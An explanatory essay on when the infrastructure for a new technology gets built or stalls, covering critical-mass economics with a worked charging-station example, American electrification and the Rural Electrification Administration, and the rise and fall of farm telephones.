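# When the infrastructure a new technology needs gets built, and when it stalls

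## Why a technology can wait for its infrastructure

Many technologies need complementary infrastructure, meaning shared equipment or networks that must be in place before the technology is useful and that its buyers cannot simply buy with it. A mobile phone, for example, makes calls only within range of a mast. Electric light needed power lines, farm telephones needed wires and exchanges, magnetic levitation trains needed guideways, broadband needed cables, and hydrogen and battery-electric cars needed places to refuel. Artificial intelligence now needs power, computing sites and data.

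The infrastructure for a new technology sometimes goes up within a few years and sometimes stalls, which can mean that nobody starts building, that work stops part-way, or that the network opens and then shrinks. The usual explanation is the chicken-and-egg problem, in which users wait for the infrastructure while its builders wait for users. Brozynski and Leibowicz (2022), in *A multi-level optimization model of infrastructure-dependent technology adoption*, add that the wait can prolong the use of the older technology. The explanation is correct, but it covers two situations that call for opposite decisions, and a small calculation can distinguish them.

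### An invented town and its charging stations

Suppose a town has just begun to sell electric cars. With 5 public charging stations, 1,000 people buy the car. With 10 stations, 5,000 people do, because drivers can cross town without planning where to charge. With 20 stations, 9,000 do, and then sales level off because nearly everyone who wants the car has one. Suppose also that a station needs 300 cars to break even.

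| Stations | Cars | Cars per station | If a station needs 300 cars | If a station needs 600 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 200 | Loses money | Loses money |
| 10 | 5,000 | 500 | Earns money | Loses money |
| 20 | 9,000 | 450 | Earns money | Loses money |
| 30 | 9,000 | 300 | Breaks even | Loses money |

If a station needs 300 cars to break even, five stations with 200 cars each lose money and close. Ten stations with 500 cars each make a profit, which attracts competitors until there are about 30 stations and the profit is gone. If sales rise in a straight line between the figures in the table, six stations would serve 1,800 cars, or 300 each, and break even. Six stations is this town's threshold, the number of users or stations above which the network pays for itself and grows, and below which it shrinks.

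If each car contributes $100 a year to a station's fixed costs, a station with 200 cars falls $10,000 short of the $30,000 it needs. Subsidizing five such stations costs the town $50,000 a year. This is a start-up loss, because the subsidy can stop once a seventh station has opened and drivers have responded.

If the break-even point were 600 cars, with everything else unchanged, no number of stations would be profitable. Even with ten, the best case, each station would have 500 cars and fall $10,000 a year short. The town could keep ten stations open with a subsidy of $100,000 a year, but it would have to pay this permanently, because the stations would begin to close the year it stopped.

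In both versions, each station's accounts show a loss of $10,000 a year, and its owner can truthfully say that the cars have not come yet. To tell the versions apart, someone has to estimate how many cars each station would serve in a network larger than any the town has seen.

A permanent loss can turn into a start-up loss if costs fall. If a station's fixed cost dropped by a quarter, from $60,000 to $45,000, the break-even point would fall to 450 cars, which the town can reach with nine stations. Paying a permanent loss isn't always a mistake. Towns, for example, pay for street lighting every year without expecting a profit. But a government that has budgeted for a start-up loss and meets a permanent one will probably stop paying eventually, and the network will then shut down.

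### Where the theory comes from

Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, worked out the threshold formally while studying how a telephone company might launch a video calling service. Rohlfs (1974), in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service*, began from the fact that a communications service is worth more to each subscriber as others join. In his simplest model each person has a value *w*, the price that person would pay if the whole population subscribed. If only a fraction *f* subscribes, the person will pay *f* × *w*. Let *w* run evenly from 0 to 100 across the population. When the keenest fraction *f* has joined, the least keen subscriber has a *w* of 100(1 − *f*), and membership holds steady when the price *p* satisfies

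*p* = 100 *f* (1 − *f*).

At a price of 16, there are two solutions, with either 20% or 80% of the population subscribed. If 10% subscribe, the least keen member values the service at 0.1 × 90 = 9, less than the price, and leaves. Others follow until nobody remains. If 30% subscribe, the least keen member values the service at 0.3 × 70 = 21, so more people want to join, and membership climbs to 80%. Economists usually call the 20% threshold critical mass.

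The right-hand side of the equation never exceeds 25, so at a price of 30 the service cannot last at any size, even though 70% of people would pay 30 if everyone belonged. If everyone starts as a member, the other 30% leave, which lowers the value for those who stay. Membership falls to 70%, then 57%, and reaches zero within four more rounds. Richard Schmalensee, an economist at MIT, works through a scaled version of the same collapse in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (2011), his introduction to the paper, which he recommends to anyone studying internet services.

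Rohlfs's paper also distinguishes between the two kinds of loss, under other names. A service has "viability" if some group of users exists that the seller can serve without losing money. The "start-up problem" is the cost and difficulty of getting from no users to that group. Rohlfs called subsidies too small to reach that group "worse than useless." He also conceded that a real seller never knows in advance whether the service is viable, and that promotional costs, though temporary, may be ruinous. He thought a smaller network, or none, was sometimes the better choice.

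Rohlfs thought a network could start more easily where people mostly want to reach a few particular contacts. Two people who call each other constantly will each pay for a telephone even if nobody else has one, and he thought pairs like this explained much of the telephone's early success, when it was still a private-line service. Stand-alone value is what the first piece of a network is worth to its user before the rest exists. A technology with high stand-alone value has a low threshold, or none.

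Rohlfs's subscribers rented their equipment and could quit at any time, but car buyers have to commit, and investors in charging stations even more so. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro considered buyers who have to commit. They wrote a buyer's willingness to pay as *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is the stand-alone value and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of a network whose expected size is *y*. Suppose an electric car that can be charged only at home is worth $2,000 less than its price to some driver, and a dense public network would add $3,000. The driver will buy the car if they expect the network to be built, and will stay with petrol if they don't. If most drivers share the same expectation, it comes true. A credible promise to build the network can therefore have some of the same effect on sales as building it.

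Katz and Shapiro also separated direct network effects, as with telephones, from indirect ones, where more computers of one type bring more software for it. Electric cars and charging stations have indirect effects. They also concluded that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist making their products compatible with others, even when compatibility would benefit society, while small firms tend to favour it. Getting every carmaker to use a common plug may therefore take pressure from outside the industry.

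Economists then began to treat the two groups of users as customers who can pay different prices. Caillaud and Jullien (2003), in *Chicken & Egg*, modelled competing go-betweens, such as matchmaking websites, that need both sides present and can charge each side separately. A natural strategy for a go-between is to subsidise one side until it joins and recover the money from the other. Rochet and Tirole (2003) argued more generally that such a business chooses how to divide its total price between the two sides as well as how high to set it. Makers of video game consoles, for instance, collect a royalty from game developers on each copy sold. Oren and Smith (1981), in *Critical Mass and Tariff Structure in Electronic Communications Markets*, had already built a model that gives both the threshold and the size at which growth ends, which correspond to six and 30 stations in the invented town.

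Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that economists had badly modelled network effects, the benefits that grow with the number of users, and had applied the idea where it did not belong. Their main objection was that these benefits do not prove market failure, because whoever owns the network can charge for them and so has a reason to build. This objection is stronger where one company can own the whole system than where carmakers, station owners and electricity companies are separate firms, each of which gains when one of the others spends.

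### Thresholds outside the models

Cars that run on compressed natural gas are the closest real case to the invented town, because several governments tried to launch them and the results differed widely. In *An empirical analysis on the adoption of alternative fuel vehicles*, Yeh (2007) compared eight countries. New Zealand's government set targets and lent drivers the full cost of converting a petrol car, and by 1985 gas cars had a little more than 10% of the market. The government withdrew the favourable loan terms that year, and the market eventually disappeared. In Argentina, gas cars had reached about 17% of the market, and their share was still growing when Yeh wrote.

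New Zealand's collapse fits either version of the town. Perhaps 10% was still short of the threshold and the country would have reached it with a few more years of loans, or perhaps gas cars there would have needed loans indefinitely. Market shares alone can't show which. Yeh's preferred measure, the number of vehicles per refuelling station, helps more because it bears on both the station owner's income and how far drivers have to go for fuel. Worldwide there were about 5.1 million gas vehicles and nearly 9,000 stations at the time, or roughly 570 vehicles per station. Yeh also cites surveys and travel simulations suggesting that drivers no longer see fuel as a major obstacle once the number of new stations reaches 10 to 20% of the number of petrol stations.

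Flynn (2002), in *Commercializing an alternate vehicle fuel*, found that a shortage of places to refuel was the main barrier to natural gas vehicles in Canada. Conditions in the mid-1980s favoured the fuel, but adoption stayed below the level suppliers needed to survive in a competitive market, and existing stations failed to become profitable.

In *Technology Adoption and Critical Mass*, Zhou and Li (2018) fitted a model to data on electric car sales and charging stations in US metropolitan areas. They estimated that more than half of these areas faced a threshold below which the market would fall back to no adoption. This is a model estimate, not a count of markets that actually collapsed, but it suggests that some areas of a country can face a threshold while others do not. Zhou and Li calculate that a subsidy aimed at the areas with a threshold would have led to considerably more sales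 than the uniform national subsidy.

### Ways over the threshold

Four approaches recur, and builders often combine them.

- Subsidise one side, either the users or the infrastructure, until the other side follows.
- Have one firm build both, as Tesla did with its cars and chargers.
- Begin with an anchor customer, one user large enough to justify building the infrastructure alone.
- Use something already installed, as gas cars did in countries that had pipelines.

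Subsidies can go to charging stations or to cars. In *Network Externality and Subsidy Structure in Two-Sided Markets*, Springel (2021) estimated that in Norway between 2010 and 2015, a dollar spent on charging stations led to more than twice as many extra electric-car purchases as a dollar off the price of the car. The advantage reversed as spending grew, because the effect of station subsidies tapers off faster. In the invented town, likewise, the sixth station matters a great deal and the twenty-fifth hardly at all. Brozynski and Leibowicz's model gives a compatible result. The best policy in it often puts more money into chargers than into cars, and the two subsidies mostly replace rather than reinforce each other.

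A company that builds its own infrastructure doesn't have to wait for others, but it may duplicate what they build. According to *Cap or No Cap?* (2022), firms build too few public fast chargers because drivers of rival brands can use them even if the rival paid nothing. Tesla avoided this problem for its customers by building its own network, but this approach takes more stations than the country would need if everyone shared.

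Anchor customers can be cheap to recruit. Corts (2010), in *Building out alternative fuel retail infrastructure*, studied American government fleets of flex-fuel vehicles, which run on petrol or on E85, a blend of 85% ethanol and 15% petrol. The flex-fuel version of a car typically costs the same as the ordinary one, so requiring fleets to buy it costs the government almost nothing while apparently bringing in a sizable number of E85 pumps, as Corts points out in *Flex Fuel Vehicles and Alternative Fuel Infrastructure*. This works only because flex-fuel cars can burn petrol where there is no ethanol nearby, whereas hydrogen cars have no fallback fuel.

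### Four tests

Success at one stage says little about the next, so it helps to put four questions to every project separately.

Announcements are a poor guide to what gets built. The completion rate is the share of announced or requested projects that eventually operate, and the abandonment rate is the share of planned projects that their backers drop before construction starts.

Availability, the share of time that installed equipment is working, also affects whether a network passes the threshold. If the town's ten stations work only half the time and drivers treat them as five, 1,000 people buy the car instead of 5,000, and a network that looked safely established loses money.

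One test of a network is whether people use it as much as its builders expected. A network can open on schedule and run perfectly but still have 200 cars using it when it needed 300. The result can also depend on when use is measured, since New Zealand's gas stations would have passed this test in 1985 and failed it later.

Lead time is the time from ordering or applying for something to having it in use. A longer lead time increases the start-up loss. If a town pays $50,000 a year to keep five stations open until the next ones are ready, it pays $150,000 when those take three years to open. For large electricity users, the wait often begins in an interconnection queue, the list of power plants or large users waiting for a grid connection. Some builders avoid the queue by generating electricity on their own site, which is called behind-the-meter power.

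The answers for past projects can also help forecast new ones. Forecasters call these past cases a reference class, and the forecast depends heavily on which cases they choose. Someone judging natural gas cars by Argentina alone would have expected a boom, but by New Zealand alone would have expected the stations to close.

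## Electricity for cities, factories and farms, 1882 to the 1950s

By 1930, less than fifty years after the first power stations opened, private companies had wired nearly every American city and town but only about one farm in ten. The obstacle was mostly commercial. Engineers could send power 100 miles by 1915, and most farmers lived within that distance of a generating station, according to *Rural Lines—USA*, the Rural Electrification Administration's history of the programme that eventually connected the farms.

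### Why private money wired the cities

A central station is a generating plant that sells power over wires to many customers. Thomas Edison's company opened one on Pearl Street in New York on 4 September 1882, three weeks after a much smaller one began running in Appleton, Wisconsin. Samuel Insull, once Edison's private secretary and later head of Chicago's electricity company, said in a speech at Yale that Appleton, Pearl Street and a third station in Milan all soon earned a substantial return (Insull, 1916, *The Progress of Economic Power Generation and Distribution*). He said electricity became attractive to investors within two or three years, while gas had taken 24. Insull was promoting his own industry, but investors did keep putting money into it.

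Each station could cover its costs by serving a few streets. A lamp on Pearl Street was just as useful to its owner if the next district had no wires, so nobody had to build a national network before the first customers could benefit. A station needed few customers, and could easily reach them in a dense city. The economists Lewis and Severnini quote a 1925 trade journal that put the number of customers per mile of line at 50 to 200 in a city and three in the country. If a mile of line cost $2,000 in both places, each city customer would have to cover $10 to $40 of it and each farmer $667.

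Using a power station only for lighting was still expensive. When Insull took over a Chicago station in 1892, the city had about 20 stations, which together served 5,000 customers in a population of a million, according to a PBS profile. Electricity was a luxury because the company had to build enough plant to meet evening demand for lighting, and most of it stood idle the rest of the day. Engineers measure how fully a plant is used by its load factor, which is its average output as a share of its peak.

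Suppose a kilowatt of plant and wire costs its owner $35 a year in interest and depreciation. If customers use it four hours a day, it delivers 1,460 kilowatt-hours a year, and the fixed cost is 2.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. If they use it twelve hours a day, the fixed cost falls to 0.8 cents. A customer who uses power at midday is therefore much cheaper to serve than one who adds to the evening peak.

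Insull therefore charged each customer a fixed fee for the capacity needed to meet that customer's highest demand, plus a price for each unit used, according to the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group. Because the fixed fee already covered the capacity, a customer could add daytime use cheaply. *The Development Of The Central Station Part 3*, a period account from Chest of Books, describes some other companies that charged a lower rate during certain hours and fitted meters with two dials.

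Insull also went after the largest users, which in the late 1890s were the electric streetcar and elevated railway companies, as the historian Harold Platt told PBS. They were anchor customers, since one contract could use a good part of a station's capacity during the day. Within ten years of his arrival, Insull had a virtual monopoly on central-station service in Chicago, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago.

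By 1916 Insull estimated that his company supplied 46% of all the power the city could use, at a load factor of 40 or 41%. With the whole of the city's business, he expected a load factor of 50 to 60% and a fall of about a third in interest and depreciation costs per unit. A saving that large requires a load factor of about 60%, because a plant running at 60% instead of 40% spreads the same fixed costs over one and a half times as many units. He also imagined electricity companies doing all the work of the settled United States, leaving out the desert and "the purely agricultural country."

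### Factories had to change before they gained

Factories were natural daytime customers for electricity, but most were slow to switch. In 1900 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, while Devine (1983) estimates that steam engines provided around 80%. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine typically turned a long steel shaft that drove the machines.

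A factory owner could replace the engine with an electric motor, but the shafts, belts and building stayed as they were. Many owners chose a compromise, the "group drive," in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for several machines. David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that owners waited to electrify mainly because it didn't pay to scrap plants that still worked. Power was also expensive at first. It became much cheaper in real terms after 1914–1917, as utilities built larger stations and joined their networks.

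In the 1920s firms built many new plants and could give each machine its own motor, an arrangement called "unit drive." Walls no longer had to hold up heavy overhead shafts, so a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines placed in the order of the work. A repair in one department no longer stopped the rest of the factory. Paul David made this argument well known in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which he wrote when economists were puzzled that computers had raised measured productivity so little.

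Productivity growth in manufacturing sped up as factories electrified. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity, meaning output relative to labour and capital together, had grown by less than 1% a year in manufacturing for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. David and Wright also found that capital became more productive in the industries that were electrifying fastest.

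They credit higher wages as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed, and hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to reorganise work even without electricity. Separating the two causes would take records of individual factories, but the original census returns for manufacturing no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) therefore uses reports from North Carolina's labour department to follow that state's factories between 1905 and 1926.

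Builders of infrastructure can overestimate how soon it will be fully used. Electric wires reached many factories long before the owners had reason to use them fully. Full use required a new building, which each owner had to pay for and which made sense only when the old one wore out or the business expanded.

### The farms that stayed dark

Nearly nine in ten urban and non-farm rural homes had electricity by 1930, according to *Electrifying Rural America* (Sablik, 2020). The share of farms with electricity rose from 3.2% in 1925 to about 10% in 1930, but the Depression then nearly stopped progress, and the share was 10.9% in 1935.

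Other countries had electrified a larger share of their farms than the United States. In 1935 about 90% of farms in Germany and Japan had central-station power, as did 90 to 95% in France and 60% in New Zealand, according to RE Magazine, the trade magazine of America's electric cooperatives. The magazine is not a neutral source, and part of the difference is probably because many French and German farmers lived in villages, while most American farmers lived on separate farmsteads.

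Distance can't be the whole explanation, because the share of farms with power also varied greatly within the United States. In 1935 it was 47.5% in Washington, 29.8% in Idaho, 27.5% in Oregon and 5.5% in Montana, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. Companies built lines to farms that were near a main road out of a city or needed a lot of power, as irrigated farms in California did. Elsewhere their lines seldom went more than a mile or two past the edge of town.

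Some farmers paid for lines themselves, but only those with enough cash could do so. In 1914 a group in Yellow Medicine County, Minnesota, formed a company and bought its own poles, wire, transformers and meters, at a cost of $400 to $750 a farm, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Rural Electrification Administration in Minnesota*. The line served 26 farms by the end of that year and 50 by 1921.

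### What the Red Wing experiment found

The electricity industry wanted to know whether farm customers could ever be profitable. The Northern States Power Company, equipment makers, farmers and the state university built a test line near Red Wing, Minnesota, that went live on 24 December 1923, according to ASABE, the American society of agricultural engineers. It served nine customers. Manufacturers lent the participants appliances and farm machinery free for three years.

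Lewis and Severnini (2016) report in *The Value of Rural Electricity* that each farm paid $6.90 a month for power, plus 5 cents for each of the first 30 kilowatt-hours and 3 cents for each one after that. The company set these rates to cover its costs with three customers per mile, but the six-mile line had only half that many.

The planners expected each farm to use about 200 kilowatt-hours a month. Average monthly use across eight farms rose from 120 kilowatt-hours in 1924 to 307 in 1927, when a farmer would have paid about $17 a month. Lewis and Severnini digitised the meter records and found that the home, including lighting and water pumping, accounted for 71% of the farms' spending on electricity. This made use steadier through the year than farm work would have. They conclude that the results cast doubt on the industry's belief that farm lines could not pay.

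A less encouraging follow-up, the University of Minnesota's *The Trend in the Use of Electricity on the Farm* (1934), gives readings for six of the farms over a decade. Their average use fell from 280 kilowatt-hours a month in 1927 to 171 in 1930 and 111 in 1934. Most had given up their electric cookers because they could burn wood from their own land, and several stopped hatching chicks because commercial hatcheries were cheaper. But the families on all the original farms, including any who had since taken them over, still had electricity and were satisfied with it.

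Red Wing partly supported both sides. Farmers valued power enough to keep paying for it through the Depression, but a company that had based its plans on 1927 usage would have lost money by 1934.

### Why the utilities would not build

The industry had other evidence against farm lines. In 1923 its trade body, the National Electric Light Association, supervised the building of twelve rural lines for 359 families, and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000. Utilities that did offer to serve farmers often asked them to pay for the line in advance, at $2,000 to $3,000 a mile, and then charged them more for power than they charged people in town.

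In 1935 a committee of private utilities told the government that rural electrification was "a social rather than an economic problem." It argued that farmers' incomes were too low and that they needed help with wiring and appliances more than they needed lower rates. It also said that very few farms that needed power for major operations lacked it. At the time, 89% of farms had no electricity. The committee offered to spend the whole federal budget for rural electrification itself if the government would lend it the money.

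Morris Cooke, the engineer President Roosevelt had chosen to run the programme, called the claim about incomes "sheer nonsense." He pointed to a survey of the Mississippi Valley which found that for every farm with electricity, seven had a car and four had a telephone. He had also led a small team that itemised the labour and materials for a rural line and concluded in 1933 that companies could build one for $300 to $1,500 a mile less than they claimed.

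The utilities thought the loss was permanent and that lending would not eliminate it. Cooke thought much of it came from expensive lines and high rates, and that cheaper lines and lower rates would eliminate that part.

### How the REA worked

Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935 as part of an unemployment relief programme, with $100 million for loans or grants. Cooke insisted on loans, and on hiring skilled workers instead of the unemployed. The Rural Electrification Act of 1936 authorised the agency to make loans over the next ten years and gave it $40 million a year after the first year. Loans had to be "self-liquidating," meaning that the income from selling power would repay them within 25 years. The interest rate followed the government's own cost of borrowing, while similar loans cost about 6%.

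Cooke expected power companies to apply. Few did, and he thought their proposed rates too high to consider. The loans went mainly to cooperatives, which the farmers owned and controlled, with one vote per member. Forming one took several steps:

1. Organisers signed up members at $5 each. The REA was likely to approve a loan if they found three members to the mile.
2. They incorporated under state law. Many states had no law that covered electric cooperatives, so in 1937 the REA wrote a model one, and 23 states had given cooperatives legal standing by 1940.
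3. They asked landowners for the right to run wires across their property, without payment. Cooperatives had collected more than a million of these permissions by 1941.
4. They found a supplier of wholesale power at a low price, since power made up about three-quarters of what a borrower paid out each year.
5. The REA checked the plans, lent the full cost of the lines, and approved the manager.

The members did not mortgage their farms. The loan was secured on the lines, and a member stood to lose only the $5.

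The third and fourth steps could stop a project. One owner who refused permission could add hundreds of dollars to the cost of a route, and a wholesale price a fraction of a cent higher could make a sound project unsound. If no supplier would agree to a reasonable price, the REA could lend a cooperative the money for its own generating plant, but it seldom had to. Only about $10.75 million of the $358 million it had allotted by February 1941 went to generators, according to the Rural Electrification Administration's *Electricity for the Farm* (1941), and the cooperatives bought more than half of their power from private utilities.

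The REA's engineers also redesigned the line. Stronger wire allowed longer spans, which cut the poles needed from about 30 to 18 a mile. They dropped the crossarm on ordinary lines, standardised the parts, and sent crews down the road one after another, each doing a single job. The average cost fell to $941 a mile on the first nine projects and below $825 by 1939. An ice storm in eastern Iowa in the winter of 1938 broke telephone wires in more than 200,000 places and brought down over 5,000 telephone poles, while the REA lines in the area had 200 breaks and one broken pole.

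To show how much this mattered, the calculation here gives the monthly payment each farm would need to make to pay off a mile of line over 25 years, with three farms to the mile. It excludes the cost of power, upkeep and meters.

| Cost per mile | Interest rate | Monthly payment per farm |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 6% | $4.35 |
| $825 | 6% | $1.79 |
| $825 | 3% | $1.32 |

Most of the savings came from cheaper construction, and cheap government credit saved less than 50 cents more. A utility that built at the old cost and borrowed at the market rate could truthfully report that a line with three farms to the mile was unprofitable.

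Density remained a problem even at the lower cost. Suppose one mile of road has five farms and the next has one. If the lines are built separately, at $825 a mile and 3% interest, each farm on the first mile pays 79 cents a month and the lone farm on the second pays $3.95. If one cooperative builds both and charges everyone alike, each farm pays $1.32. The REA called this "area coverage." It fails if a rival serves the dense mile first, and some utilities did so by building "spite lines" almost overnight once a cooperative had formed.

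Cooperatives couldn't fully follow the principle of area coverage at first because they had loans to repay. One in Georgia told a farmer that a line to his home would cost him $165, so he spent $50 moving the house to the line. In 1944 Congress removed the ten-year limit on the REA's lending, cut the interest rate to a flat 2% and lengthened the loans to 35 years, which made sparse areas easier to serve. From 1950 each borrower had to promise area coverage in its loan contract.

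Members had to use enough power to cover the payments, and the REA took the utilities' advice on this point. It lent money for wiring and appliances, and group contracts cut the cost of wiring a farm from about $70 to $55. A touring tent show demonstrated the equipment. A survey of one project a year after the power came on found irons and radios in 84% of homes, washing machines in 63% and refrigerators in 20%. Average use on REA lines was still 50 kilowatt-hours a month in December 1939, less than half what the Red Wing farms used in 1934. It reached 146 by 1951.

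### What it built, and how fast

The farm shares below come from the Rural Electrification Administration's own history, apart from the figure for 1930.

| Date | Farms with central-station power | The REA programme at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | About 10% | Not yet created |
| 1935 | 10.9% | First loans |
| June 1940 | Over 30% | $268 million in loans, over 250,000 miles of line |
| July 1942 | 38.3% | War shortages halt most building |
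| June 1949 | Over 78% | Over $1 billion paid out |
| June 1951 | 84% | 3.5 million customers |
| June 1952 | 88% | Over 1,000 systems running |
| June 1957 | 95% | 4.4 million customers |

The postwar figures are approximate. The same history puts the share of farms with electricity at just over 77% in June 1950, slightly lower than a year earlier. RE Magazine gives 90% for 1950, which is hard to reconcile with the REA's estimate that 16% of farms still had no electricity in 1951. By about 1960 the programme had paid for 1.4 million miles of line and connected 4.8 million customers. In 1949 Congress also let the REA make loans for telephone service.

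Borrowers repaid the loans, and by September 1980 the agency had written off only $44,478 of the $35.5 billion it had lent or guaranteed. The government charged less interest than a private lender would have, however, so repayment doesn't show that the lines needed no subsidy. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback 2013) estimates that the discount on a typical early loan of $230,000 was worth about $43,000, or 19% of the loan. The 2% rate lasted until the end of 1972, long after most farms had power.

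### Did the loans help the farm economy?

Kitchens and Fishback compared 1,377 counties with fewer than 20,000 people, in the states where most of the early projects were. They tested how much measures such as the value of farm output changed in each county between about 1930 and 1940, depending on the REA loans per farm it received between 1935 and 1939. Comparing each county with its own past removes any fixed difference between counties. They also controlled for starting conditions, other New Deal spending, and distance from the nearest power station and transmission line in 1935, because the REA preferred projects that were cheap to supply.

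The average loan in counties that received one was $77 a farm, in 1967 prices. It raised the value of farm output by about 3%. Output still fell by about 12% over the decade, but the estimate implies that it would have fallen by about 15% without the loans. The value of land and buildings per acre fell by about 16% instead of 20%. The loans also accounted for about 13% of the fall in infant mortality. Effects on shops and manufacturing were small.

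As a check, the two economists ran the same test on the changes of the 1920s, before the REA existed. If the loans had gone to counties that were already improving faster, the test would have shown a link between the later loans and the earlier growth. They found none. The check covers only some of the outcomes, though, and the two distances explain only 3.3% of the variation in loans per farm. Much of the rest must have depended on things such as how energetic the local organisers were, and energetic communities may also have recovered faster from the Depression.

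Lewis and Severnini instead used the timing of new power plants between 1930 and 1960, which changed the cost of supplying nearby farms. They estimated that access to electricity raised the value of a farm by about $50,000 in 1990 prices, while a line cost $7,200 to $16,000 a mile. By these estimates, a mile of line was worth building for a single farm. They also estimated that families would give up 32% of a year's income to live in an electrified home. Sablik reports a later estimate of 24%.

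### Would the utilities have come anyway?

If farmers valued power that highly, companies should have been able to make money supplying it. Sablik gives two explanations for why they didn't try harder. The economist John Neufeld argues that competition had faded. In the 1920s rival companies had hurried to claim city customers, but by the 1930s large holding companies owned many of the utilities and nobody was pressing them to move into the countryside. Carl Kitchens suggests that the city companies may have expected to expand into farm areas later, and that the cooperatives created competition for territory that nobody had claimed.

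The record after 1935 gives this some support. The REA's systems had 691,000 customers by February 1941, and about three-quarters of the customers on a typical project were farms. By a rough count, those farms were about half of all the farms that gained power after 1935, so private companies would have connected most of the rest. Kitchens and Fishback give a much higher figure for REA lines, 956,000 farms by 1940, which would mean the companies connected far fewer. Either way, some utilities began to build in areas they had ignored, once a cooperative threatened to take them.

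We can only guess how long farmers would otherwise have waited. From 1925 to 1930, before the Depression had its full effect, the share of farms with power rose by about 1.4 percentage points a year. At that rate it would have reached 95% in the early 1990s. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, and falling costs would probably have sped it up, so private companies might well have reached that level decades earlier, though it's much less likely that they would have done so by 1957.

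### When the line is there and people don't connect

The American result may not transfer to poorer countries. Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram tested this with an experiment in 150 communities in western Kenya, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2020). The national grid had already reached these communities, but most households near it were not connected. A connection cost about $400. The researchers offered a fixed discount to households in randomly chosen communities, while households in other communities faced the full price.

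About 1% of households connected at full price, about a quarter at a 57% discount, and nearly all when the connection was free. Connecting many homes at once lowered the cost per home, as it had for American cooperatives. But households still valued a connection at less than it cost to supply, even when the whole community joined. Those who connected used very little electricity, and the researchers found no meaningful gains in income, health or schooling over the next few years.

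They warn that other obstacles, including a lack of credit, slow paperwork and frequent power cuts, may have lowered demand. In a separate 2020 article, which Sablik cites, the same three economists compare the American programme with those of other countries. They conclude that its loans for wiring and appliances were crucial to its success because they created demand for power from the start.

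## Telephones on farms, 1894 to the 1970s

Telephones reached American farms long before electricity did. Nearly 39% of farms had a telephone in 1920, but only about 3% had power from a central station in 1925. By 1940 the share with telephones had dropped to 25%, and more farms had power than telephones. The share passed its 1920 level again only in the early 1950s, and the number of farms with telephones did not do so before 1959.

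### How farmers wired themselves

Alexander Graham Bell's two basic patents ran out in 1893 and 1894. Until then his company had a legal monopoly and sold mainly to businesses and wealthy households in cities. Thousands of rival companies, known as the independents, then entered the business. Many began in the small towns and farm districts that Bell had neglected, and between 1902 and 1907 the independents controlled about half of the country's telephones, according to *The Telephone War* (Mueller, 1989).

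Even the independent telephone companies thought farm lines too expensive to build. *A brief history of barbed wire fence telephone networks* (Emerson, 2024) quotes the historian Ronald Kline, who found that these companies openly advised farmers to buy telephones, put up their own lines and form cooperatives. Many farmers did, and their mutual lines were cheap.

- Each family bought its own telephone, often by mail order from Sears or Montgomery Ward. Two dry-cell batteries supplied the current for speech, and a hand crank turned a small generator, the magneto, that rang the bells. American Heritage's *high wire act* describes farmers in West Virginia who set up lines this way.
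- One wire was enough, because the current returned through the ground. Sometimes the wire was the top strand of a barbed-wire fence.
- Twenty or more homes could share a wire, an arrangement called a party line. Everyone heard every ring, and a pattern of long and short rings told each family which calls were theirs.
- Members cut the poles and did the work. In North Dakota they also wired each other's houses, according to ND Studies' *Telephone*.

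By 1917 the United States had more than 53,000 telephone companies, and over 51,000 of them took in less than $5,000 a year, according to *Rural Telephone Service* (1974), the Rural Electrification Administration's history of its own telephone programme.

Farmers could have telephones without power lines because the telephones ran on batteries. In 1920 about 2.5 million farmhouses had telephones. No more than about 450,000 had electricity of any kind, including those with their own generators, according to USDA's *Farm Facilities Roads and Farm Machinery*.

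Farmers wanted the telephone for company as well as business. State Historical Society of Iowa's *Telephones On Farms* (1902), a newspaper article, blamed loneliness for perhaps nine in ten of the young men who left farms for towns, and welcomed the telephone as a cure. Farmers could also use it to call a doctor or check local market prices. On some systems the operator rang every home at seven in the evening and read out the time, the weather forecast, market prices and the news.

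A farm line was worth having even with very few users, because a family's contacts were mostly the neighbours on the same wire. Ten families could build a useful system even if it connected to nothing else. Rohlfs expected networks to start easily in such cases.

Bell and the independents refused to connect their systems, so in 1914 a Bell subscriber in Louisville, Kentucky, could call some nearby towns but not others. Mueller argues that this refusal helped telephones spread, because each side tried to sign up more places than the other. He traces the wide reach of the American telephone to this competition and thinks the regulated monopoly that followed contributed little.

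### The fall in figures

The table uses the agricultural census series in USDA's *Telephone-Farms Reporting, by Divisions and States*, and leaves out Alaska and Hawaii.

| Year | Farms with telephones | Share of US farms | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 2.50 million | 38.7% | 61.9% | 19.8% | 32.0% |
| 1930 | 2.14 million | 34.0% | 59.5% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| 1940 | 1.53 million | 25.0% | 42.7% | 9.4% | 28.0% |
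| 1945 | 1.87 million | 31.8% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |
| 1950 | 2.06 million | 38.2% | 61.5% | 16.1% | 50.9% |
| 1954 | 2.33 million | 48.8% | 70.6% | 26.2% | 67.2% |
| 1959 | 2.41 million | 65.0% | 80.8% | 45.3% | 80.7% |

The best-known study of the fall in farm telephones is the sociologist Claude Fischer's *Technology's Retreat* (1987). It estimates that one million farms lost their telephones, at least a third of the farm homes that had ever had one.

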